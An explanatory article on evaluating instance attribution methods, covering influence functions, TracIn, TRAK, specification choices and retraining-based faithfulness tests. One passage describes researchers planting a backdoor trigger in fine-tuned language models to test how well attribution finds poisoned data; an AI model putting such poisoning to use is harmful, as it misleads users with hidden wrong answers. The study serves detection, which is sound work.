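# How to evaluate instance attribution: criteria and combined frameworks for methods that trace predictions to training examples

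## How a prediction is traced to training examples

Instance attribution methods score each training example by how much it contributed to something the model does, usually a single prediction. Researchers also call this training data attribution, data attribution or influence analysis. Feature attribution instead scores the parts of an input, such as the pixels of an image, and component attribution scores the internal parts of a network. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that all three rely on much the same techniques.

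*Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) traces instance attribution to work in the 1960s and 1970s on linear regression, where one bad data point can pull the fitted line arbitrarily far. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought it to neural networks. Practitioners now use it to find mislabelled training data, choose what to train on, and trace facts in a language model's output to the training documents behind them.

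*IAEval* (Gu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the basic terms with film reviews. Suppose a classifier labels fragments of reviews as positive or negative, and a user wants to know which training reviews led to its prediction for "feels like a project better suited for…". That fragment is the query, the input or output whose prediction the user is tracing. An attribution method gives every training review an attribution score for this query. The highest score, 0.97, goes to a complaint that a film feels too much like an infomercial, and the next, 0.90, goes to one about a film that seems "something to endure". The top-ranked examples form the evidence set, and the user decides how many to include.

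Each score applies to one training example and one query, so the same training review can matter a lot for one query and very little for another. The sign is usually interpreted as in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), where a positive score means that removing the example should lower the model's confidence in its prediction, and a negative score means that removing it should raise that confidence. The scores also depend on which model behaviour one chooses to measure.

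### The leave-one-out effect and the influence function

The most direct way to measure what an example contributed is to retrain the model without it. The resulting change in the model's behaviour is the leave-one-out effect. Measuring it for every example in a set of 50,000 images takes 50,000 more training runs. The influence function approximates this effect from a single trained model.

Write ℓ(z, θ) for the loss on training example z, a measure of how badly a model with parameters θ does on it. Training looks for the θ that minimises the average loss over all n examples:

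L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(zᵢ, θ)

If one example z is given a small extra weight ε, training minimises L(θ) + ε ℓ(z, θ). Setting ε = 0 gives the original problem, while setting ε = −1/n removes z by cancelling its share of the average loss. The influence function uses the solution's rate of change at ε = 0 and extrapolates linearly to ε = −1/n to estimate the solution without z.

The rate follows from the fact that the gradient, the vector of slopes with respect to the parameters, is zero at a minimum:

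∇L(θ) + ε ∇ℓ(z, θ) = 0

Differentiating with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

H · dθ/dε + ∇ℓ(z, θ) = 0

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes its curvature. Solving for dθ/dε and multiplying by −1/n gives the estimated change in the parameters when z disappears:

θ₋z − θ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ)

Usually the interest lies in some behaviour f, such as the loss on the query. The chain rule then gives the form that appears in Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Data Attribution*:

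f(θ₋z) − f(θ) ≈ (1/n) ∇f(θ) · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ)

The gradient ∇ℓ(z, θ) tends to be large when the model fits z badly, which gives outliers more weight. The inverse Hessian accounts for what Koh and Liang describe as the resistance of the other training points. The model moves further when pushed in a direction that those points hardly constrain. The term ∇f(θ) keeps only the part of the movement that affects the query.

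A simple example is a model that always predicts its one parameter, θ. With loss ½(z − θ)² and training examples 2, 4 and 9, the best θ is the mean, 5. Without the 9, the mean is 3, so the leave-one-out effect on the prediction is −2. The gradient of the loss at 9 is 5 − 9 = −4, the curvature is 1, and f is the prediction, with slope 1. The influence function therefore estimates the effect as (1/3) × 1 × (−4) = −4/3.

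The estimate, −4/3, has the right sign but is a third smaller than the true change, −2. The error arises because the formula uses the curvature (the Hessian) of the loss over all three examples, although only two remain. Deng and colleagues describe a similar method, the one-step Newton update, which uses the curvature over the remaining data. Here that curvature is 2/3, and dividing −4/3 by it gives −2. The error also shrinks as the dataset grows. Removing z from n numbers shifts their mean by (mean − z)/(n − 1), while the influence function gives (mean − z)/n, so with 1,000 examples the estimate is off by a tenth of a percent.

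Even with three examples, the influence function ranks them correctly. Removing the 2 raises the prediction by 1.5 and removing the 4 raises it by 0.5, while the influence function estimates increases of 1 and 1/3. It would therefore score perfectly on a test that compares rankings but not on one that compares sizes.

This derivation is harder to apply to neural networks because it assumes that the loss is strictly convex, with a single minimum, and that training has reached it. Deep networks generally meet neither condition. Koh and Liang use damping, which adds a small constant to the diagonal of the Hessian, to keep the inverse stable. The Hessian's size is also an obstacle, since a model with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries. Many later methods are largely ways of approximating that matrix or avoiding it.

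### The main families of methods

Representation similarity scores a training example by how closely its representation matches the query's. An input's representation is the list of numbers the network computes from it just before the output layer. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) compares cosine similarity, dot product and distance as measures of this match. The resulting explanation is easy to understand (this picture is a cat because similar pictures were cats), but the score doesn't take the training process into account or estimate what would happen if the example were missing.

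Gradient similarity compares the directions in which training on each of two examples would move the parameters. Grad-Dot takes the dot product of their loss gradients, which amounts to an influence function without the Hessian. Grad-Cos takes the cosine, so an example cannot rank high just because its gradient is large.

TracIn, introduced by Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, estimates how much each training example reduced the query's loss during training. One gradient step on example z, with step size η, lowers the query's loss by roughly η times the dot product of the loss gradients for z and the query. TracIn scores z by adding up these reductions over every step that used it. In the idealised version, which uses the true reductions, the scores of all training examples add up to the total fall in the query's loss over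 the run. On a small digit classifier, the estimated and actual changes per step had a correlation of 0.978. The practical version, TracInCP, uses only a few checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that this shortcut may reduce accuracy.

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, use a theorem that the final layer's weights are a weighted sum of the training examples' representations if training penalises the size of those weights and stops where the gradient is zero. The model's raw output for a query then splits exactly into one term per training example. In one of their cases, a model had labelled an antelope as a deer. Among the training images with the most negative terms, they found many that showed an antelope with another animal and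 carried the other animal's label. However, the method depends only on the final layer's representation, while influence functions draw on the whole model (*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, 2021).

*TRAK* (2023) treats the trained network as linear in its parameters. It compresses each gradient by random projection, typically to tens of thousands of numbers, corrects for overlap among the training gradients, and averages over several trained models to reduce noise. It needs a differentiable model, and its accuracy is limited by that of the linear approximation. TrackStar adapts the approach to language models with billions of parameters and rescales every gradient to unit length, so its score is a cosine similarity.

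EK-FAC keeps the influence function and approximates the Hessian. It treats each layer separately and approximates the layer's curvature with two small matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients passed back to it. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices replace a matrix with a million rows and a million columns. A correction to the eigenvalues makes the approximation more accurate.

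SOURCE and MAGIC differentiate through training, so they do not assume that training reached a minimum. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an open-source attribution library, describes both. MAGIC works backwards through every update of the run to find how the query's loss changes with the weight on each training example. SOURCE divides the run into a few segments and treats gradients and curvature as constant within each. Quirke and colleagues generally advise using whatever comes closest to full differentiation within the available budget. Outsiders have only the final checkpoint of models such as Llama, so they can differentiate through training only for fine-tuning they run themselves. MAGIC's derivative is exact, but it only approximates the effect of removing an example, because removal is a large change in weight. In the example with 2, 4 and 9, an exact derivative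 also gives −4/3.

To compute datamodels, a researcher retrains the model on many random subsets of the training data, records each retrained model's output on the query, and fits a linear regression that predicts the output from which examples were in the subset. Each example's coefficient is its attribution score. The linear datamodeling score, a widely used test of whether attribution scores predict the results of retraining, also uses random subsets.

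The simplest baseline is BM25, a search-engine formula that scores a training text by the words it shares with the query. Rare words add more to the score, each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and the formula lowers the scores of long texts. BM25 takes little compute and doesn't use the model, so its scores are the same whatever model was trained on the data. Quirke and colleagues hold that overlap in words or meaning typically does not predict influence. BM25 is therefore a useful comparison, because if a method that needs more compute does no better, there is no evidence that its access to the model helped.

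In the table, z is a training example, q the query, h a representation and g a loss gradient. A positive score means that z supports the prediction.

| Method | Score of z for q | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Representation similarity | cos(h(z), h(q)) | One forward pass per example |
| Grad-Dot, Grad-Cos | g(z)·g(q), or cos(g(z), g(q)) | One gradient per example |
| TracInCP | Σₜ ηₜ gₜ(z)·gₜ(q) over checkpoints t | Several saved checkpoints |
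| Representer points | α(z) h(z)·h(q), where α(z) = −(1/2λn) × slope of z's loss in the model's raw output, and λ is the weight penalty | A penalised final layer at zero gradient |
| TRAK | φ(q)·(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φ(z) × (1 − p(z)), where φ is a projected gradient of the model's output, Φ stacks φ for all training examples, and p(z) is the probability of z's correct label | Gradients, ideally from several models |
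| TrackStar | cos(G(z), G(q)), where G is a projected gradient with a curvature correction | Gradients from one model |
| EK-FAC | g(q)·(K + λI)⁻¹g(z), where K is the layer-by-layer curvature and λ the damping | Gradients and two small matrices per layer |
| SOURCE, MAGIC | −(derivative of q's loss with respect to the weight on z) | Checkpoints, or control of the training run |
| Datamodels | β(z), the regression coefficient of z | Many retrained models |
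| BM25 | Σ over query words w of rarity(w) × saturated count of w in z | The text alone |

### Why nobody can check the scores by eye

For feature attribution, several datasets exist in which people have marked the words that justify a label. Gu and colleagues found no equivalent for instance attribution and call it unrealistic to annotate an influence score for every training example and every query. A hundred queries against 50,000 training images would take five million judgements. Annotators also couldn't know the answers, because influence depends on how the training procedure uses the data. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that computing one example's exact effect on a neural network can be NP-complete in the worst case, so no efficient general method is known. They also note that even the random seed can change the effect significantly.

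People can judge how closely a training example resembles the query, but resemblance is an unreliable guide to influence. Koh and Liang trained a simple classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and looked at the influences on one test image of a 7. Many of the harmful training images were 7s written so differently that they made the model less confident in the right answer. Without the Hessian, the same formula marked every training 7 as helpful and every 1 as harmful. Conversely, a training example that closely resembles the query can have almost no influence by this formula if the model already fits it confidently, since its gradient is then close to zero. Deng and colleagues list this among the criticisms of influence functions, though it is debatable whether it is a defect or a correct result.

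Retrieving training examples by similarity can still be useful. *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP* (2021) found that simple retrieval returns different training examples from gradient-based methods but has similar desirable characteristics. Because two methods can select different examples and both seem reasonable, the choice between them depends on what the user needs from a score.

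Faithfulness means that scores match the real effect of training examples on the model. Stability means that scores stay similar under changes that should not matter, such as a new random seed or a near-identical query. Plausibility means that people find the returned examples sensible as an explanation. For example, an image of a dog is not a plausible reason for the label "cat". Usefulness means that the scores improve a task or a person's decision more than simpler tools do. Resource use is the computing time, memory and storage that a method needs.

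That list omits "robustness" because authors use the word for several different things. Hammoudeh and Lowd use it in the statistical sense, for a regression that a single outlier cannot shift far. Deng and colleagues apply it to rankings of training examples that change little despite the randomness of training, and elsewhere to numerically stable approximations of the Hessian. Hanawa and colleagues list it as a requirement on explanations, separate from faithfulness and plausibility. A claim that an attribution method is robust therefore means little unless it specifies what the method is robust to.

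## Which counterfactual question a score answers

In the earlier example with training values 2, 4 and 9, removing the 9 moves the prediction from 5 to 3, a larger change than removing either of the other values. If we instead measure the loss on a query whose correct answer is 4, removing the 9 leaves the loss at 0.5, because 5 and 3 are equally far from 4. The 9 is therefore the most influential example when we measure the prediction but the least influential when we measure this loss, even though both calculations are exact.

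Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, argue that much of the disagreement between attribution methods is of this kind. They define what a score should equal by three choices, which together form a specification, S = (B, P, T). B is the behaviour, a number measured on the model at the query. P is the intervention, the change made to a training example, such as removing it or giving it more weight. T is the training process that turns this change into a new model, which could be anything from a single gradient step to full retraining. The influence of example k on query q is

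I(q, k) = E[B(q; θₖ) − B(q; θ)]

Here θ is the actual model, and θₖ is the counterfactual model that T produces after the intervention on example k. E averages over any randomness in training. A positive value means that the intervention raises B. If B is the model's confidence in a prediction, removing an example that supports the prediction gives a negative value, so anyone comparing methods has to align the signs of their scores first.

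Specification mismatch occurs when two methods have different targets, and approximation error occurs when a method estimates its own target badly. As an example of approximation error, the influence function estimates that removing the 9 changes the loss on the query above by −4/3. A drop that large is impossible because the loss is only 0.5 and a squared error cannot be negative. If two methods share a specification and still disagree, at least one of them is inaccurate, but we can't tell which from the disagreement alone.

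The −4/3 has approximation error if the target is the effect of removing the training example, but it is exact if the target is the effect of a tiny change in the example's weight, scaled up. Li and colleagues classify influence functions by that tiny change, as the table shows.

| Method | Behaviour | Intervention | Training process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature similarity | Linear output on the query | Add an auxiliary loss | One gradient step |
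| Gradient similarity | Query loss | Give the example more weight | One gradient step |
| Trajectory methods, such as TracIn | Query loss | Give the example more weight | Steps added up over training |
| Influence functions | Query loss | Give the example slightly more weight | Re-optimisation near the trained model |
| Leave-one-out | Any | Remove the example | Retraining |

Feature similarity involves no training, so Li and colleagues construct a specification for it. They freeze the network's features φ and place a linear output f(x) = w·φ(x) on top. The auxiliary loss is −f(xₖ), so minimizing it raises the output on training example k, whatever its label. One gradient step of size η adds η φ(xₖ) to w, which raises the output on the query q by exactly η φ(q)·φ(xₖ), the dot-product similarity scaled by η. Similarity has no approximation error under this specification, but few users want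 to know the effect of a single step that ignores the label. A specification can be constructed to fit a score after the fact, so being exact for some specification is little reason to use the score.

In gradient-based methods, the training process determines the factor between the query's gradient and the training example's gradient. Influence functions use the inverse Hessian, while gradient similarity uses only the step size.

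### A test with exact answers

To see how much each choice matters, Li and colleagues trained a regularised logistic regression on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images. This model has a single best solution, so they could compute the effects of different specifications accurately. They varied one choice at a time and compared the rankings of 1,000 training examples using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. They repeated the test on a small neural network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs in ten classes.

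| Choice varied | Rankings compared | τ, FashionMNIST | τ, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Query loss and soft margin | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Behaviour | Query loss and hard margin | 0.747 | 0.944 |
| Behaviour | Query loss and logit | 0.408 | 0.501 |
| Intervention | Removal and extra weight of 0.001 | 0.914 | −0.052 |
| Intervention | Removal and extra weight of 0.1 | 0.771 | 0.060 |
| Training process | One step and five steps | 0.957 | 0.970 |
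| Training process | One step and inverse Hessian | 0.043 | 0.058 |

The logit is the model's raw score for the correct class. The hard margin is the logit minus the highest score among the other classes. The soft margin m is the log-odds of the correct class, and its gradients also appear in fact tracing. For a single query, the soft margin gives the same ranking as the loss, because the loss equals log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) and so falls whenever m rises. Over many queries the two rankings can differ, because the loss barely changes with m when the model already gives the correct class a high probability. The loss therefore gives most weight to the queries the model gets wrong.

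Rankings from one gradient step and from the inverse Hessian are almost unrelated even on this simple model. A low correlation between gradient similarity and influence functions is therefore not evidence that either is inaccurate. The near-zero agreement between removal and extra weight on CIFAR-10 is harder to interpret, because the signs of the two effects matched for only 5 to 11% of candidates, far below the 50% expected by chance. This may reflect an offset shared by all candidates, such as the effect of optimising for longer, as well as a difference between the interventions.

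Li and colleagues then held the specification fixed and compared each linear estimate with the change it was meant to predict. As the gradient step grew, agreement fell for the loss and the hard margin but stayed high for the logit, which is a linear function of the parameters in this model. The inverse-Hessian estimate also got worse as the extra weight increased.

### Choosing the behaviour in practice

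Computing exact references for each example takes too much computation for larger networks, so Li and colleagues planted bad training data for those networks and measured how well methods found it. In one test, they trained an image classifier on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images with 20% label noise. They used each method to rank these images by estimated harm to predictions on 5,000 other images with trusted labels. They scored each ranking by the area under its precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.2 here for a random one.

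Replacing the loss with the logit raised TracIn's AUPRC from 0.349 to 0.602 but lowered it from 0.535 to 0.421 for LiSSA, an iterative way of computing influence functions. LiSSA did best with the hard margin, at 0.587. Retraining without the 10% of images that TracIn ranked as most harmful raised test accuracy by 3.2 percentage points when TracIn used the logit and by 1.1 when it used the loss. Removing random images lowered accuracy by 1.7 points.

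The other tests used language models fine-tuned on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions with written explanations. Li and colleagues planted a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when a trigger appears. In 500 of the 5,000 training examples, the prompt had the label "Review Set" and a note about a "calibration protocol", and the answer was wrong. Another 500 had the same note with the label "Practice Set" and kept the right answer. The note alone was harmless, so a method had to find the harmful combination of label and note.

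On Qwen3-8B, TracIn found the poisoned examples with an AUPRC of 0.872 when it measured influence on the answer's logit. The AUPRC fell to 0.481 with the loss averaged over the whole response, and to 0.104, no better than chance, with the loss on the explanation alone. This is expected, because the wrong answer is a single token after a long and correct explanation. Removing the 500 examples that TracIn ranked highest by answer logit, then retraining, cut the backdoor's success rate from 81% to 5%, about as low as removing all the poisoned examples did. In a separate test, where some training examples had mismatched explanations, the explanation loss worked better than the answer margin (the answer's lead over the strongest alternative). Gradient similarity scored 0.596 at finding those examples with the explanation loss and 0.242 with the answer margin.

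Switching gradient similarity from response loss to answer margin helped much more on Gemma-2-9B, where AUROC rose from 0.447 to 0.728, than on Llama-3.1-8B, where it rose from 0.488 to 0.545. AUROC is the chance that a random poisoned example ranks above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing. Even on Llama, the share of poisoned examples in the top 5% of the ranking rose from 16% to 65%, so a user who inspects only the top of the list would notice a large improvement despite the small change in AUROC. Llama was also an exception to the general pattern because plain representation similarity had a higher average AUPRC (0.626) than any gradient-based score, though it varied widely between training runs.

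These results are strong evidence that the loss is a poor default, but they don't show how much of the gain comes from choosing a better question. Without exact references, the effects of mismatch and approximation error can't be separated. The linear estimate was more accurate for the logit than for the loss in the FashionMNIST test, so some of the logit's advantage may come from smaller approximation error. The best behaviour also differed between methods, and Li and colleagues could identify it only because they knew which examples they had planted. A user might have guessed that the answer token mattered for the backdoor, but it is much less obvious why TracIn should work best with the logit and LiSSA with the hard margin.

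### What influence functions approximate in neural networks

Influence functions often agree poorly with leave-one-out retraining on neural networks. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) divides the discrepancy into five parts. The paper calls two of them errors and the other three gaps, because those three reflect a different question from the one leave-one-out retraining answers.

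The warm-start gap arises because influence functions start from the trained parameters, while leave-one-out retraining starts from the initial ones. A network has many good solutions, and the two starting points can lead to different ones. The proximity gap comes from damping, which in effect penalizes moving far from the trained parameters.

The non-convergence gap exists because people usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. Suppose that training on 2, 4 and 9 stopped at a prediction of 4. Continuing without the 9 lowers the prediction by 1, to 3. But continuing with all three values would have raised it to 5, so removing the 9 accounts for a difference of 2. Bae and colleagues regard the effect of longer training as a nuisance, and argue that influence functions are more useful than retraining in this respect because they leave it out.

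The two errors are linearisation error, from replacing a curve with a straight line, and solver error, from inverting the Hessian only approximately. In the networks that Bae and colleagues tested, both were smaller than the gaps. They therefore define a target that includes the gaps, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It is the θ that minimises

(1/n) Σ D(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θˢ, xᵢ)) − ε ℓ(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

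where θˢ are the trained parameters, which need not be at a minimum of the loss. D measures how far the predictions on the training data have moved from those of the trained model. The middle term pushes the loss on z upwards, with ε = 1/n standing for removal, and the last term is the damping penalty. In effect, the PBRF describes how the model would change if it had to fit z less well while keeping its other predictions and its parameters close to where they were.

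At θˢ the measure D and its gradient are both zero, so the rate of change with ε is exactly (G + λI)⁻¹∇ℓ(z, θˢ), where G is the Gauss-Newton matrix, a common approximation to the Hessian. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applies this damped formula to language models. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes it as the exact influence for a different object. This holds for very small ε, but at ε = 1/n the formula still has linearisation error.

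Bae and colleagues removed random training examples from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and compared the changes in test loss with the influence estimates. For a small fully connected network, the estimates had a correlation of −0.55 with retraining from scratch, 0.22 with retraining from the trained parameters, and 0.98 with the PBRF. For ResNet-20, a deeper image network, the correlations were 0.09, 0.02 and 0.81. They used only 20 removals per network, so the individual correlations are imprecise, but the PBRF was the closest match for all five networks. More damping reduces both errors but widens the proximity gap, so a developer can make influence functions estimate the PBRF more accurately while moving the PBRF further from the effect of removing examples.

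People who have only a finished model can't use retraining as a reference. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* that such users should measure how sensitive the model is to an example, because they cannot recover what the example contributed. They propose a different reference, which is to train the finished model further with and without the example and average the difference over random seeds. In the earlier case that stopped at 4, the difference is 3 − 5 = −2, which excludes the effect of longer training.

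They derive both gradient similarity and influence functions as approximations to this reference. On tabular data, Grad-Dot matched it well at first but often got worse as further training continued. Influence functions were more stable but never matched it as closely as Grad-Dot did at its best. The length of further training is therefore also part of the specification, because it can change which method looks more accurate. On image and text data, all the methods matched the reference much less closely.

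### Measuring more than the average

Li and colleagues' formula averages over training runs. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats that average as one option among several. Training on the same data with different seeds gives a distribution of models, and the paper defines an example's influence as the difference between the distributions with and without that example. One can compare the distributions by their means, their variances, or the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far one distribution must shift to become the other.

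Suppose that every training run with an example gives the query a probability of 0.6, while without the example half the runs give 0.2 and half give 1.0. The mean influence is zero, yet without the example the prediction depends entirely on the seed. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a milder case in a small regression task. Removing one example shifted the mean most, but removing a different one changed the distribution most. This second removal shifted the mean only modestly but made the model's output much more uncertain. They note that the linear datamodeling score evaluates only mean influence, and they propose versions that evaluate the other measures.

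This view also weakens the conclusion that influence functions fail to predict removal. Removing one example from a large dataset barely shifts the distribution of trained models, so the change seen in a single retrained model is mostly retraining noise. Mlodozeniec and colleagues describe leave-one-out as "not broken, just noisy". They also prove that, under certain conditions, differentiating through a long training run converges to the influence function, apart from movement in directions where the loss is flat. The proof assumes that training settles in a local minimum, but not that the minimum is unique. Influence functions may therefore describe the shift in the distribution well even when they predict an individual retrained model badly.

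### Replacing the loss with a concept

A user who asks why a model gives harmful advice wants to explain a trait, but the loss on one harmful response also depends on that response's topic and wording. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaces that loss with B = v·a(x), where a(x) is the network's internal activation on the query and v is a direction in activation space that represents the trait. The rest of the influence function stays the same, so any difference between the two methods' scores comes from the choice of behaviour B.

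They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets that each mixed benign examples with harmful or faulty ones, such as bad medical advice or insecure code. They then ranked the examples by influence on an "evil" trait, removed the top-ranked ones, retrained, and had another language model rate the result. The concept measure outperformed the ordinary loss on all four datasets. For a response about revenge that also mentioned identity checks and speech laws, the loss pointed to training data about legal terms and tax relief, while the concept measure pointed to data about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

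The results on real data were mixed. On OpenAssistant, a collection of human-written conversations, Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions when Kowal and colleagues kept more than 10% of the data, and slightly worse, though within the margin of error, when they kept very little. The best method projected each training example's activations onto v. Training on the 5% of the data that it rated safest gave the same benchmark score for instruction following as training on the full dataset, with an "evil" score of 0.8 instead of 2.3. But projection doesn't model the effect of training, and in the earlier tests it sometimes failed completely on a dataset of mathematical mistakes, which don't resemble the trait they produce. A concept measure also depends on v. If that direction doesn't track what the model does, even an accurate score won't explain the model's behavior.

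Other measures answer narrower questions. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) subtracts a training example's influence on an incorrect sentence ("There are all cars") from its influence on a nearly identical correct one ("There are few cars"), so that influence on the shared wording largely cancels. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) scores a set of training examples by how much more uncertain the prediction becomes without them. Its formula uses the inputs and the trained network but not the labels, so it is poorly suited to finding wrong labels.

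### Choosing a reference for evaluation

A test of accuracy must first compare a method with the counterfactual it is meant to approximate. For gradient similarity, that means taking the gradient step and measuring the behaviour again. For damped influence functions, the reference is the PBRF, and for someone who has only the finished model, it is further training. If a method does badly against its own reference, the cause is approximation error, and a better solver or a closer estimate of the Hessian may help. Bae and colleagues likewise argue that a well-defined target lets researchers test each algorithmic choice directly during development.

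A user can still reject a method that agrees closely with the PBRF. A company that plans to delete one supplier's documents and retrain from scratch needs to know how the new model will behave, and a correlation of 0.98 with the PBRF doesn't measure that. Bae and colleagues respond that common uses of influence functions, such as finding mislabelled examples, don't usually depend on exact retraining effects. That is a fair defence for those uses, but the company does need to know the effects of retraining.

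The company's question also concerns a group of documents, while most of the specifications above change one example at a time. Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024), in *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, interviewed 10 people who work with machine learning and surveyed 31 model developers, and found a general preference for attribution to groups over single examples. They criticise the field for developing ever faster ways to approximate the effect of removing one example without asking whether users need to know that effect.

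## Faithfulness tested by retraining

The company that plans to delete a supplier's documents can test an attribution method by deleting some training data, retraining, and comparing the new model with what the scores predicted. The three main versions of this test remove single examples, the examples a method ranks highest, or random subsets of the training set. All three use a retrained model as the reference, but some attribution methods are designed to estimate something else.

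### Correlation with leave-one-out effects

The tester takes a trained model, a query and a list of training examples, and measures each example's leave-one-out effect, usually on the query's loss. The result is the correlation between these measured effects and the method's estimates.

Koh and Liang used this test to check influence functions. They trained a logistic regression on 55,000 MNIST digits, picked one test image that it misclassified, and took the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence in either direction. The estimated changes closely matched those measured by retraining. They also tried a support vector machine, whose loss has a sharp corner where the second derivative is uninformative. The influence function greatly overestimated the changes for this model, but computing it on a slightly smoothed loss gave a correlation of 0.95 between estimated and measured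 changes. For a small convolutional network that had not converged, the correlation was 0.86.

That last figure comes from a test that favored the influence function. Koh and Liang continued training from the existing parameters for 30,000 steps, which avoids the warm-start gap. They also measured only the 100 training images that the influence function ranked as most influential, so the test would have missed any important image that the function scored near zero. Picking the extremes also tends to raise a correlation, because large positive and large negative effects are easy to tell apart, while most training examples have effects close to zero.

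Later work on neural networks was less favourable. Bae and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the match with retraining depended on the network's width and depth, the strength of weight decay, how the Hessian was inverted, and even the query. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024), which introduced SOURCE, compared several methods when different numbers of training examples were removed. Every method's correlation with retraining fell sharply when only one example was removed.

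The same paper includes a control with linear and logistic regression solved to the exact optimum. Influence functions predicted single removals well there, and they did better on small removals than on large ones, as expected of a linear approximation. The opposite pattern in neural networks fits Mlodozeniec and colleagues' explanation that retraining noise hides the effect of a single removal. A low leave-one-out correlation on a neural network is therefore weak evidence against a method.

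### Removing the top-ranked examples

Removing many examples at once produces a larger effect than removing one. In a top-removal test, the tester deletes the k training examples that a method ranks highest for a query, retrains the model, and measures how far its confidence in the original prediction falls. A larger fall counts in the method's favour.

Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues ran this test on BERT, a language model, in *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*. They used SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, and 10,000 examples from MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives the average change in predicted probability over 50 queries.

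| Method | SST-2, top 50 removed | SST-2, top 500 removed | MNLI, top 50 removed | MNLI, top 500 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | −0.028 | −0.021 | −0.039 | −0.029 |
| Euclidean distance | −0.028 | −0.540 | −0.102 | −0.266 |
| Cosine similarity | −0.072 | −0.430 | −0.088 | −0.306 |
| Influence functions | −0.054 | −0.526 | −0.042 | −0.407 |
| Grad-Dot | −0.058 | −0.516 | −0.022 | −0.446 |
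| Representer points | −0.114 | −0.490 | −0.002 | −0.230 |

The best method depends on the dataset and on k, the number of training examples removed. On SST-2, Euclidean distance between representations does no better than chance with 50 removals but has the largest effect with 500. Representer points have the largest effect on SST-2 with 50 removals but almost none on MNLI. Random removals varied with a standard deviation of about 0.02, so a gap such as 0.526 against 0.540 is weak evidence of a difference.

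Pezeshkpour and colleagues conclude that simple similarity measures are competitive with gradient methods. Their results support this on SST-2, but on MNLI, removing the 500 training examples selected by Grad-Dot lowers the probability by 0.446, compared with 0.306 for the best similarity measure. To save computation, they also restricted the gradient methods to BERT's last layer, so the test compares similarity with a reduced version of influence functions.

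Another version of the test counts how many predictions flip. Bae, Lin and colleagues took 100 test examples that models trained with five different seeds all classified correctly. For each one, they removed the k training examples that the method ranked highest, retrained with three seeds, and checked whether the models got it wrong on average. With six values of k, this takes up to 1,800 training runs for each method. SOURCE flipped more predictions than the other methods did.

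The random baseline removed only training examples from the query's own class. This is a sensible precaution, because removing any set of cat pictures will lower a model's confidence when it classifies cats. A method that beats random removal from the whole dataset may be doing little more than selecting examples from the right class.

The test also works for behaviours other than a class label. In *TRAK*, Park, Georgiev and colleagues trained CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. For each of 100 target pairs, they retrained it without 400 of the training pairs, less than 0.5% of the data. Removing the pairs that TRAK ranked highest lowered the similarity between the target image and its caption by 0.36. Removing the target's nearest neighbours in CLIP's representation lowered it by 0.11, and removing the pairs TracIn ranked highest had no significant effect. Yet the nearest neighbours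 looked like better explanations in at least one case. For a captioned picture of giraffes, they all showed giraffes, while TRAK's top examples had captions containing "a couple of animals".

Quirke and colleagues applied top removal to a language model with 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on 130 million tokens, most of them related to hazardous biology, and used MAGIC to score each token's effect on a biosecurity benchmark. Retraining without the most influential 10% of tokens raised the benchmark loss by 0.062, against 0.003 for a random 10%. The difference is large, but a random sample is an easy baseline here too, since about 15% of the data was general text. Removing tokens chosen by keyword search would be a harder baseline to beat.

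A top-removal test checks only the examples that a method ranks highest. It does not show whether the method ranks the rest correctly or identifies harmful examples. Even if the method scores each example perfectly, removing the top k may not produce the largest fall. Tailor and colleagues point out that the k highest-scoring examples form the most influential group of that size only if the examples' effects are additive.

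### The linear datamodeling score

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests the whole set of scores by removing training data at random. It developed from *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022), which uses regressions to predict a network's output from its training subset. Park and colleagues turned this prediction task into a test for any attribution method. They observed that most methods treat a group's importance as the sum of its members' scores, explicitly or through a linear approximation. The scores therefore imply a prediction for every possible training subset.

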